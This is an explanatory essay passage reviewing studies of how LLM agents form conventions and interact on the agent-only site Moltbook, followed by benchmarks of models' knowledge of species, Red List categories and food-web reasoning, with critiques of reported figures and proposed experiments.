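A person can belong to a community without describing it well, so a model's mistakes about human groups don't show how it would behave in a group. Many language models now run as agents, meaning that software calls the model repeatedly and lets it act, for instance by posting a message or running a program. When many agents interact, researchers can look for things that hold human communities together, such as shared customs, returned favours and complaints about rule-breakers.

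### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a naming game that researchers had earlier tried with people. A typical group had 24 agents and a list of ten possible names, such as single letters.

1. Software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the list without knowing the other's choice.
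3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose points. Each then learns what the other chose.
4. The software adds the result to each agent's record of its own last few games, which the agent receives the next time it plays.
5. The software picks another pair.

Two agents choosing at random from ten names would match one time in ten. Suppose an agent chooses Q and loses points because its partner chose M. Its record now contains an M, which makes it a little more likely to try M with its next partner, who may then do the same. A small lead for one name can grow in this way. Nobody had told the agents that they belonged to a group, but nearly all the agents in a group usually ended up using the same name.

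The groups also settled on some names more often than others, even when single agents with no record showed no preference. A large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could convert the rest. In a 2018 experiment with people, about a quarter of the group was enough, while for language models the share needed depended on the model.

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as something people do because they expect others to do it too, such as driving on the left. The agents' shared name fits this description fairly well. It shows that systems without bodies can adjust to one another if they keep a record of past encounters and have a goal that depends on others. It isn't evidence that any of them has the concept of a community, since each agent only had to match its next partner. It also isn't a joint commitment like Jack and Sue's walk, because no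 agent owed the others anything.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a website launched in January 2026, let researchers observe agents without an experimenter pairing them up. It closely copies Reddit, a discussion site where people post in topic-based communities, comment on posts and vote them up or down. On Moltbook, only agents are supposed to post, and people can only read.

To take part in Moltbook, a person typically runs an agent on their own computer with a free program called OpenClaw. They can describe the agent's personality and interests, and they add the website's instructions to its list of regular tasks. The agent then fetches a checklist from the website, at first every few hours and from 5 February every 30 minutes. It follows the steps, which include reading recent posts and perhaps commenting or writing a post.

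The site attracted interest from Meta, but most agents were active only briefly. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected from the site's first 40 days. Daily active agents peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped by early March.

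### Who replies to whom

Researchers can treat Moltbook as a network in which a link runs from one agent to another if the first has replied to the second. In a network of four agents, for example, A and B might have replied to each other, C to both of them, and D only to A.

Reciprocity is the share of links that are returned. Two of the five links here (A to B and B to A) are returned, so reciprocity is 2/5 = 0.4.

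Clustering measures how often two agents linked to the same third agent are also linked to each other. If we ignore link direction, A, B and C form one triangle. Five paths connect one agent to another through a third, such as the path from D to B through A. Three of these paths are within the triangle, so clustering is 3 / 5 = 0.6.

Modularity measures how far a network divides into separate groups. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if each agent kept the same number of links but formed them at random. Suppose six agents form two groups of three, with every possible link inside each group and one link between the groups. Six of the seven links fall inside groups, compared with half expected by chance, so the modularity is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

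modularity: 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36

In the data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 18,855 pairs of agents had replied to each other, and there were 1,151,825 links in total.

reciprocity: (2 × 18,855) / 1,151,825 ≈ 0.033

Only about 3% of links were returned, compared with the 30% to 60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues give for human online communities. They also cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure is for people following each other, not replying to each other.

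Reciprocity was higher, though still low, when Moltbook was new. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.9% in data up to 4 February. The later figure may be slightly too low because Moltbook made it hard to download replies deep in a discussion, where agents are most likely to answer each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the full discussion for only about 7,000 of the busiest posts.

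The evidence about triangles is confusing. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, studied 17,417 agents and found more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they used for comparison. Clustering was also higher than in randomly rewired copies of the Moltbook network in which each agent kept the same number of links. But when they counted the possible patterns of links among three agents, closed triangles were rarer than in the rewired copies.

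These results are hard to reconcile, because rewiring barely changes the number of paths connecting two agents through a third, so more clustering should mean more triangles. The conflict may arise because Hou and Ji counted the patterns in a random sample of 5,000 agents, and their result could depend heavily on whether the sample included the few most popular ones. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that Moltbook has few triangles.

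Triangles may also mean less on Moltbook than among friends. People often form a triangle when one of them introduces two friends to each other. In the four-agent example, B and C could both have commented on a post by A, and C could also have replied to B. The three would then form a triangle even if they never interacted again.

| Measure | Moltbook | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity in the first days (Li and colleagues) | 12.9% | 30% to 60% in human online communities |
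| Reciprocity over 40 days (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 3.3% | 30% to 60% in human online communities |
| Clustering (Hou and Ji) | High | Lower in nearly all the human networks |
| Modularity (Hou and Ji) | High | Lower in randomly rewired copies |
| Replies received by the most popular 10% of agents (Hou and Ji) | Nearly half | 10% if all agents were equally popular |

The high modularity shows that agents replied more within some groups than chance would predict. Agents could form such groups by reading the same part of the site, without any sense of belonging to it.

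### The same topics on Moltbook and Reddit

It is fairer to compare people and agents discussing the same topics at the same time. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) does this for five communities that exist on both Moltbook and Reddit, covering consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions. It uses posts and comments from both sites during Moltbook's first two weeks.

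Agents on Moltbook contributed much less equally than users on Reddit. The most active 1% produced 47.7% of the text on Moltbook and 13.5% on Reddit. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one member of a large group does everything, was 0.84 for Moltbook and 0.47 for Reddit.

Agents were also much more likely than people to write in more than one community: 33.8% wrote in at least two of the five, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. This is partly because the five communities made up a larger share of a new, small site. But when Goyal and colleagues sampled a group of Reddit users as small as the Moltbook group, the figure among the most active was still only about 2.4%.

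This movement helps to explain why Moltbook's communities seemed so alike. A simple classifier could tell which of the five communities a text came from 60% of the time on Moltbook and 74% on Reddit. With only authors who wrote in a single community included, accuracy rose to 80% on Moltbook and stayed at 74% on Reddit. So agents that stayed in one community wrote in ways distinctive to it, and the communities seemed alike mainly because other agents wrote in more than one.

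The agents' posts used "I" 72% less often than people's posts and "we" more than twice as often. The same agents seldom answered one another, so frequent use of "we" is poor evidence of a community.

Goyal and colleagues also compared the contexts in which agents and people used 15 important words from each community. On a scale where 0 means that the average contexts were the same, the difference was 0.08 for consciousness and 0.35 for personal confessions, where the words included "grief" and "relationship". The researchers suggest that agents discuss consciousness much as people do because their training text contains plenty of philosophy about it. The results are evidence about how agents organise concepts and fit the finding that models list fewer inner states than people do.

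### Local customs, rewards and personalities

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents for about a month. They argue that the agents resemble people in responding to rewards, adopting local customs and objecting when others break them.

Researchers looked for customs by grouping similar posts within each of 189 communities and having a language model judge whether each group followed a recognisable pattern. At least one group did in 130 of the communities. Some of these patterns were just the computer code that agents posted to create units of a digital currency. Such posts made up 57% of the total, with 356,389 on 9 February alone.

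Some agents complained about that flood. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing digital currency in communities that had nothing to do with it, and 305 of those posts were complaints. One agent wrote, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the code. Some complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, report no evidence that agents enforce norms. They looked mainly at votes, and found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can complain without voting. But 305 complaints about roughly 600,000 posts is very little enforcement, and agents could easily have learned to do this from text in which people complain about spam.

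The evidence on rewards is weaker. Feng and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's posts came after the one that received the most votes. The share was about 60% for the agents with the highest total approval and about 35% for those in the middle. Approval may encourage posting, but an agent that keeps posting also has more chances to collect approval, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving extra votes to randomly chosen posts, as an earlier experiment did on a website for people.

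Agents' posts often didn't reflect the personalities their owners had given them. Feng and colleagues measured how similar each post was to its author's description of itself, then did the same with descriptions and posts paired at random. They set a threshold that only 5% of the random pairs exceeded. Just 5.8% of the real posts exceeded it, barely more than chance, compared with 11% of the comments. The currency posts probably account for some of this, since they look like code and wouldn't resemble a description of, say, a philosophical agent. The match also weakened over an agent's first week and after its most popular post. Because it was already declining, the drop after the popular post doesn't show that popularity caused the change.

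Even so, individual agents were easy to recognise. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 50 authors had written a text, using ten texts from each author. The classifier was right 80% of the time for agents and 30% for people. This is compatible with models' tendency to portray members of human groups as too alike, because an agent that keeps repeating itself is easy to recognise, whatever its stated personality.

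Agents expressed more joy and trust, and less anger, than Reddit users. Agents' hostile comments usually got no reply. Still, hostile posts received more hostile comments than other posts (13.7% against 3.6%). Feng and colleagues call this contagion, although a divisive topic could also have provoked both the post and the comments.

### How much of this comes from the agents

Many of these results may reflect Moltbook, or the people using it, more than language models. People chose the models and wrote the personalities, and some controlled what their agents posted. Goyal and colleagues cite an analysis by Ning Li that found only a minority of the agents were truly autonomous. Some accounts may not have used a language model to write at all. The most active account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data acted 58,995 times, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which looks like the work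 of a simple script.

The checklist also had a large influence. On Moltbook, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, whereas Reddit authors take part in about 30% to 40% of the discussions they start. But until about 1 March, the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies to their posts, so an agent that did only what was listed would never have found out that anyone had answered it.

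Zerhoudi and colleagues used old copies of Moltbook's instructions to see how agents responded when the instructions changed. They conclude that agents obey firm limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. After Moltbook restricted new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, average first-day activity fell by 88%. However, this drop shows little about the agents' social tendencies, because the limit blocks further posts and comments whatever the agents would otherwise do.

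The explicit steps had much less effect. Under the new checklist in March, agents were supposed to upvote anything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Answering replies also became the top priority, yet authors took part in 12.7% of discussions afterwards, compared with 13.1% before. The data cover only four days after the change, so a later effect is possible. So far, though, the earlier lack of a step for answering replies doesn't fully explain why authors rarely answered them.

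Memory is harder to assess. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, but some agents kept files about their past and read them when they started up. In a post quoted by Li and colleagues, one agent says that it wakes with no memories and checks its diary "to find out who I am". Such a diary may not record who commented on the agent's earlier posts, which the agent would need to know to reciprocate.

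### A body, a memory or something to lose

Low reciprocity on Moltbook is weak evidence that a community requires bodies. The agents lacked bodies, but most also lacked a useful record of one another and had nothing to lose by ignoring a reply. People in online communities often answer others they have never met, so reciprocity doesn't require physical contact, at least among those who have bodies and have learned elsewhere how to treat others.

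In 2006, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak summarised a rule for when repeated dealings can sustain the exchange of favours. The chance of meeting again must be greater than the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain. If the giver loses 1 unit and the receiver gains 4, that chance must be more than 1/4. The rule also assumes that each side remembers how the other behaved. On Moltbook, most agents soon disappeared, few could remember a particular partner, and a reply brought them no real benefit. Even agents with bodies would have had little reason to return favours under these conditions.

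An earlier simulation suggests that memory helps. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a small virtual town and gave each one a searchable record of its experiences. The agents formed new relationships, and after the researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the agents spread invitations and some turned up. But the agents also had jobs, daily plans and a location in the town, so memory wasn't the only difference from Moltbook.

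To separate the possible causes, researchers could use the same model and instructions in every group and vary three things independently.

| | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of others | Each session starts afresh | The agent has a record of its past dealings with each other agent |
| Something to lose | The agent keeps running whatever happens | The agent needs credits to keep running, and others can give it some |
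| Body | The agent acts only through text | The agent controls a robot that shares a room with others |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of group. The researchers would need many groups of each kind, because agents in the same group influence one another. Agents in every group should meet equally often, since robots in one room would otherwise have more chances to return favours. The researchers would also have to keep the batteries charged in the groups meant to have a body but no stakes, because a robot whose battery can run out has something to lose.

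Without telling agents to return favours, the researchers would measure whether they give more help to those that have helped them than to others. The case for needing a body would be much weaker if memory and credits raised this difference and robot bodies added nothing, and much stronger if only the groups with robots returned favours. A model might also return favours because its training text describes people doing so. The researchers should therefore check whether it still returns them when that means losing credits.

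Agents could exchange favours steadily and still lack the joint commitment that Gilbert describes. To test for joint commitment, the researchers could have two agents agree to do a task together, then offer one of them a reward for leaving halfway, and see whether it asks to be released from the agreement before it goes and whether its partner objects. An objection alone would be weak evidence, because people have written many complaints about broken promises and the partner could be imitating them. It would be stronger evidence if the partner gave up credits to avoid working with that agent again.

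## Tests of what models know about species and ecosystems

Databases hold much of what people know about ecosystems, so researchers can check a model's written answers against them, whereas they have to watch what an agent does to find out whether it would keep an agreement. They can test whether a model knows species' names, classification, habitats and diets, or whether it can work out what happens when part of an ecosystem changes. Tansley's ecosystems consist of organisms and physical conditions that affect one another, so a model could classify every frog species correctly without having the concept of an ecosystem.

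Some ecology tests don't require prior knowledge of nature. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such tests. In one, software has to find species names in scientific writing, and in the other it has to find the relations that a passage states between things like organisms and habitats. A careful reader who had never heard of the species could do well on both.

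### Four questions about 21,955 species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List records how close species are to extinction. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) used the list to test five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 21,955 species. The models could not search the web.

| What the model had to do | How Uryu marked it | Average score |
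|---|---|---|
| Choose the groups a species belongs to, from kingdom down to family | Multiple choice, with half marks for some partly right answers | 94.9% |
| List every country where it lives, from about 195 | Some credit for a partly right list | 45.6% |
| List the threats to it, from 12 categories | Some credit for a partly right list | 46.4% |
| Give its Red List category, such as "Vulnerable" | Right or wrong | 27.2% |

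Uryu concludes that models are good at retrieving facts but poor at ecological reasoning, and suspects that the way the networks are built limits them. But the four percentages aren't directly comparable. A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, and its difficulty depends on the other options. The average was 91.8% when the other options were closely related groups and 98.0% when they were random groups.

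Listing countries is much harder. According to the Red List, the Siberian salamander lives in China, Japan, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Russia. If a model answered "China, Russia and Norway", two of its three countries would be right (a precision of 2/3), and it would have found two of the five (a recall of 2/5).

Some of the paper's figures for precision and recall can't be right. It reports that 90.3% of the answers about threats included at least one correct threat. As there are only 12 categories, each of those answers found at least a twelfth of the threats to that species, which sets a minimum for the average recall:

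0.903 × 1/12 ≈ 7.5%

The paper gives 2.9%. The figures for countries have a similar problem. The models got 20.4% of the lists exactly right, which alone would produce an average recall of 20.4%. The reported average is 20.5%, so the other lists would have to contain almost no correct countries, which doesn't fit a score of 45.6% with partial credit. The paper's claim that 77% of the countries the models named were wrong is therefore unreliable.

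The score for threats may also overstate knowledge of particular species. If any partly right answer earned half a mark, the 90.3% of answers with at least one correct threat would produce a score of about 45%, close to the reported 46.4%. A model might get a similar score by naming the same few widespread threats, such as farming, for every species.

In *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?*, Dorm, Millard and colleagues (2026) tested two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on a wider set of tasks. They asked the models whether a species is present in a given place, where its whole range lies, which critically endangered birds live in a country, what threatens a species, and what traits various birds and mammals have. The models beat simple baselines by about 20 percentage points on presence, but random guessing by only about 10 points on threats. On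 range maps, they apparently reached only about a third of the maximum score. The models evidently know something about where species live, but it is easier to say whether a species is present in one place than to map its whole range.

### Whether naming a category takes judgement

According to Uryu's figures, a model that always gave the most common Red List category would have scored 32.2%. The five models did worse than that on average, although the paper's text states the opposite. GPT-4.1 did better, with 42.8%. Wrong answers were often close, such as "Vulnerable" for an endangered species. Some failures may have resulted from caution, because the models were instructed to answer "null" if they couldn't determine the category. The paper doesn't report how often they did.

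Uryu treats this task as a test of judgement because human assessors have to compare evidence with numerical thresholds. Under one Red List criterion, for example, a species is Vulnerable if its population has fallen by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. It is Endangered if the fall is at least 50%, and Critically Endangered if it is at least 80%.

But the models received only the name of each species, without the numbers to compare with the thresholds, so they could only recall the category or guess it. Recall may also have been harder than usual, because assessors had reviewed all these species in 2022 or 2023 and older text might give an outdated category.

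To test judgement, a researcher could tell a model that the population of an unnamed frog fell by 55% over three generations, and ask for its category under this criterion. The answer is Endangered, and a model could work it out without recalling anything about the species. Until somebody gives the same models both kinds of question, the low score is better evidence of gaps in memory than of poor reasoning. Uryu also left out models trained to reason before answering.

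### Better knowledge of vertebrates

The models scored higher on vertebrates than on most other organisms. In the classification task, they scored 95.6% on vertebrates, 89.1% on invertebrates and 87.5% on fungi. The differences were larger when the models had to name the countries where species live, with scores of 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi. They were also larger for Red List categories, where the models scored 35% on vertebrates and 19.3% on plants. Their best Red List score was 50.8%, on mammals.

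Uryu attributes this to how much people study and write about each group, which makes it another case of reporting bias. Language may also contribute. Uryu cites research finding that 65% of the references in national biodiversity assessments are to non-English work, which international reviews largely ignore.

But popularity can't explain every difference. The models were better at listing countries for amphibians (59.2%) than for mammals (51%), perhaps because many amphibian species each live in one small area. The study also included only 193 mammals, and the groups may contain different proportions of each Red List category, which could raise or lower their scores.

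The people who wrote the training text have bodies and still pay more attention to mammals than to fungi, so models' lack of bodies does not explain this bias.

### Who eats whom

Text often describes a species without naming the others it depends on. *CLADE* (2026) took 23,694 recorded interactions, such as a caterpillar feeding on a particular plant, and checked the Wikipedia article on the species that eats, pollinates or infests the other. The article named the other species in only 3.9% of cases and gave just its genus or family in another 7.1%. In the remaining 89%, the article gave none of these names, though another article or a scientific paper might mention the species.

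Many interactions between species aren't in the scientific literature. Someone has to observe both species at the same moment, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of species. A marsh with 100 species has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900. *Link prediction in ecological networks under extreme taxonomic bias* (2025) estimated which fruit-eating animals spread the seeds of which plants, partly from the habits of related species, and found many likely interactions that nobody had published. Some other interactions are known only to people who pass them on in speech, as the elders in Alaska did with beavers and belugas.

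These gaps make it hard to mark a test about food webs. If a model answers that a certain beetle eats a certain moss, and the database has no record of this, the model may have made it up or correctly inferred something no one has recorded. *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature* describes interaction data as among the most limited and biased in ecology, and uses language models to collect more from published papers.

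Researchers also use language models to build whole food webs. The system in *AI-Driven Knowledge Synthesis for Food Web Parameterisation* sorts species into groups and produces a table of what each group eats. Spillias (2025) presents this kind of work in *Marine ecosystem modelling with generative AI*, along with a way to automate the development of ecosystem models. But the first system draws on databases of species and their interactions, so a good food web would be evidence of what the model can do with that help rather than what it learned in training.

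### Taking the newt out of a pond

Even a complete list of who eats whom doesn't show what happens when one species disappears. In an invented example, shrimp and snails in a pond both eat moss, and the shrimp get to it first. A newt eats both the shrimp and the snails. The moss grows fast enough to feed 20 small animals, and the newt keeps the shrimp down to 12. Without the newt, the shrimp multiply until they eat all the moss.

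food left with the newt: enough for 20 − 12 = 8 snails

food left without the newt: enough for 20 − 20 = 0 snails

A model might apply a rule common in its training text, that prey increase when their predator disappears. It would then be right about the shrimp but wrong about the snails. Or it might draw on a famous 1960s experiment in which the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of Pacific shore and mussels crowded out many other species. This would give the right answer, but perhaps only by luck.

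A tester can find out by changing one link. In a second pond, the snails eat algae, which the shrimp don't eat. There, the snails also benefit when the newt disappears.

| How the model answers | Both eat moss | Snails eat algae |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers that prey increase without their predator | Right about shrimp, wrong about snails | Right about both |
| Remembers that one species crowds out the others | Right about both | Wrong about snails |
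| Traces each effect through the food web | Right about both | Right about both |

A model still has to recall facts about a real pond, because it can't work out what newts eat by reasoning alone. But if it gives the same answer for both ponds, it isn't using the food web it was given.

Researchers could generate thousands of such questions automatically. *Coarse-Graining Cascades Within Food Webs* (2025) uses artificial food webs in which each population is either large or small, and its predators and prey influence whether it changes. A program that simulates webs like these could supply the right answers to questions about invented species, which no language model could have read about.

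### Newer models in a sealed habitat

*Reasoning4Sciences*, a review from June 2026, says the use of reasoning models in ecology is still at an early stage. The tests of ecological knowledge it discusses are those by Uryu and by Dorm and colleagues. The most relevant results for newer models come from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents played 20 text-based games whose rules they had to discover themselves.

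In one game, Ecosphere, the player stocks a sealed habitat with plants, animals and microbes, waits 30 simulated days, and scores points for the animals still alive. The hidden rules include those of the first pond above, where one newt can keep the shrimp scarce enough for the snails to survive. Animals also produce waste, which poisons the habitat if it has too few microbes to clear the waste.

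Each player had five attempts. Claude Opus 5.5's best attempt averaged 80% of the highest possible score, GPT-6 Astra's 69% and GPT-5 Mini's 46%. The best student reached 85%. Comparing the best of at least 21 students with a model's average over three runs favours people. Across all 20 games, the average student's best attempt scored 44%, and ten of the 11 models scored higher with the same software.

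The researchers also checked whether nine of the models had discovered particular rules. Each worked out the newt's role in at least one run, but only two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, found the best possible way to stock the habitat. Understanding each relation was evidently easier than planning with all of them at once.

The models may have learned little about ecosystems by playing. In Ecosphere, Opus 5 scored 75% with no memory of earlier attempts and 63% with full records of them, though the difference may be chance because each version was run only three times. In Grapevine, a game about how an effect spreads through an invented network, it scored 12.5% without records of earlier attempts and 71% with them. Opus 5 probably owed much of its Ecosphere score to things it already knew, such as that a habitat needs plenty of plants, few predators and something to break down waste.

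Another game, DreamGarden, has creatures that no model could have read about. One action increases the number of weavers, which increases the jelly a turn later, which increases the spores a turn after that. Of these three, only the spores earn points, so the action seems useless at first. Seven of the nine models discovered this chain in at least one run. Opus 5's best attempt averaged 84% of the estimated maximum, the same as the best student's.

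This is good evidence that models can follow a delayed effect through several populations. That ability is much closer to having the concept of an ecosystem than knowing which family a frog belongs to is. The result doesn't show that text alone would be enough, because the leading models also learned from images and every player could act and observe the results.

Real ecosystems have far more relations than these games. A design from cell biology could help test whether models understand a real ecosystem. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* asked models to write out networks of signals inside cells, compared a heart-muscle network with one that experts had compiled, and simulated how the models' networks would respond to a disturbance. An ecologist could ask a model what eats what in a particular lake, use its answer to simulate the loss of the pike, and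 compare the result with a lake that lost its pike. The ecologist could also ask the model directly what would happen. If its prediction didn't match the simulation, it probably wasn't using the food web it had described.

Conservation workers may care more about whether a model can find out what has worked before than about what it can predict. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in systems that search for evidence about conservation actions. They consider well-designed systems as good as experts at finding this evidence. This is useful, but it depends on someone having already tried the action and published the result.

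### Whether going outside would help

None of these studies tests whether models score poorly on ranges and threats because they lack direct experience of nature. Uryu and Dorm and colleagues compared the models' answers with expert data, not with people's answers to the same questions. A botanist would probably also do badly if asked to name the Red List categories of thousands of beetles, frogs and fungi from memory.

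No study has compared models with people who learned their ecology only from books. Such a study could choose a marsh whose managers plan to raise the water level, and ask ecologists who work there, students who have only read about it, and models given the same reading to predict the effects. If the ecologists did better than students with similar training, their time in the marsh would probably be the reason. If the students did as well as the ecologists and the models did worse, the models' lack of visits to the marsh couldn't explain the difference. Their lack of any direct experience of water, mud and animals still could, because the students would have had that experience elsewhere.

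A field visit would be little help with the Red List questions. Someone looking at frogs in a pond can't see that the species has declined by 55% over three generations, or that it also lives in four other countries. Assessors learn this from maps and repeated surveys. *Towards ecologically meaningful foundation models* (2026) proposes training models on many kinds of ecological data, because the evidence is scattered across different types and scales. Such models still wouldn't have bodies, but they would have more information about the world than text provides.

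Experience outdoors may matter more for abilities that these tests don't measure, such as noticing that a marsh is unusually quiet for the time of year. Another such ability is thinking of the right relation between species without a prompt, which the Menominee fishermen did more readily than other experts who knew the same fish.
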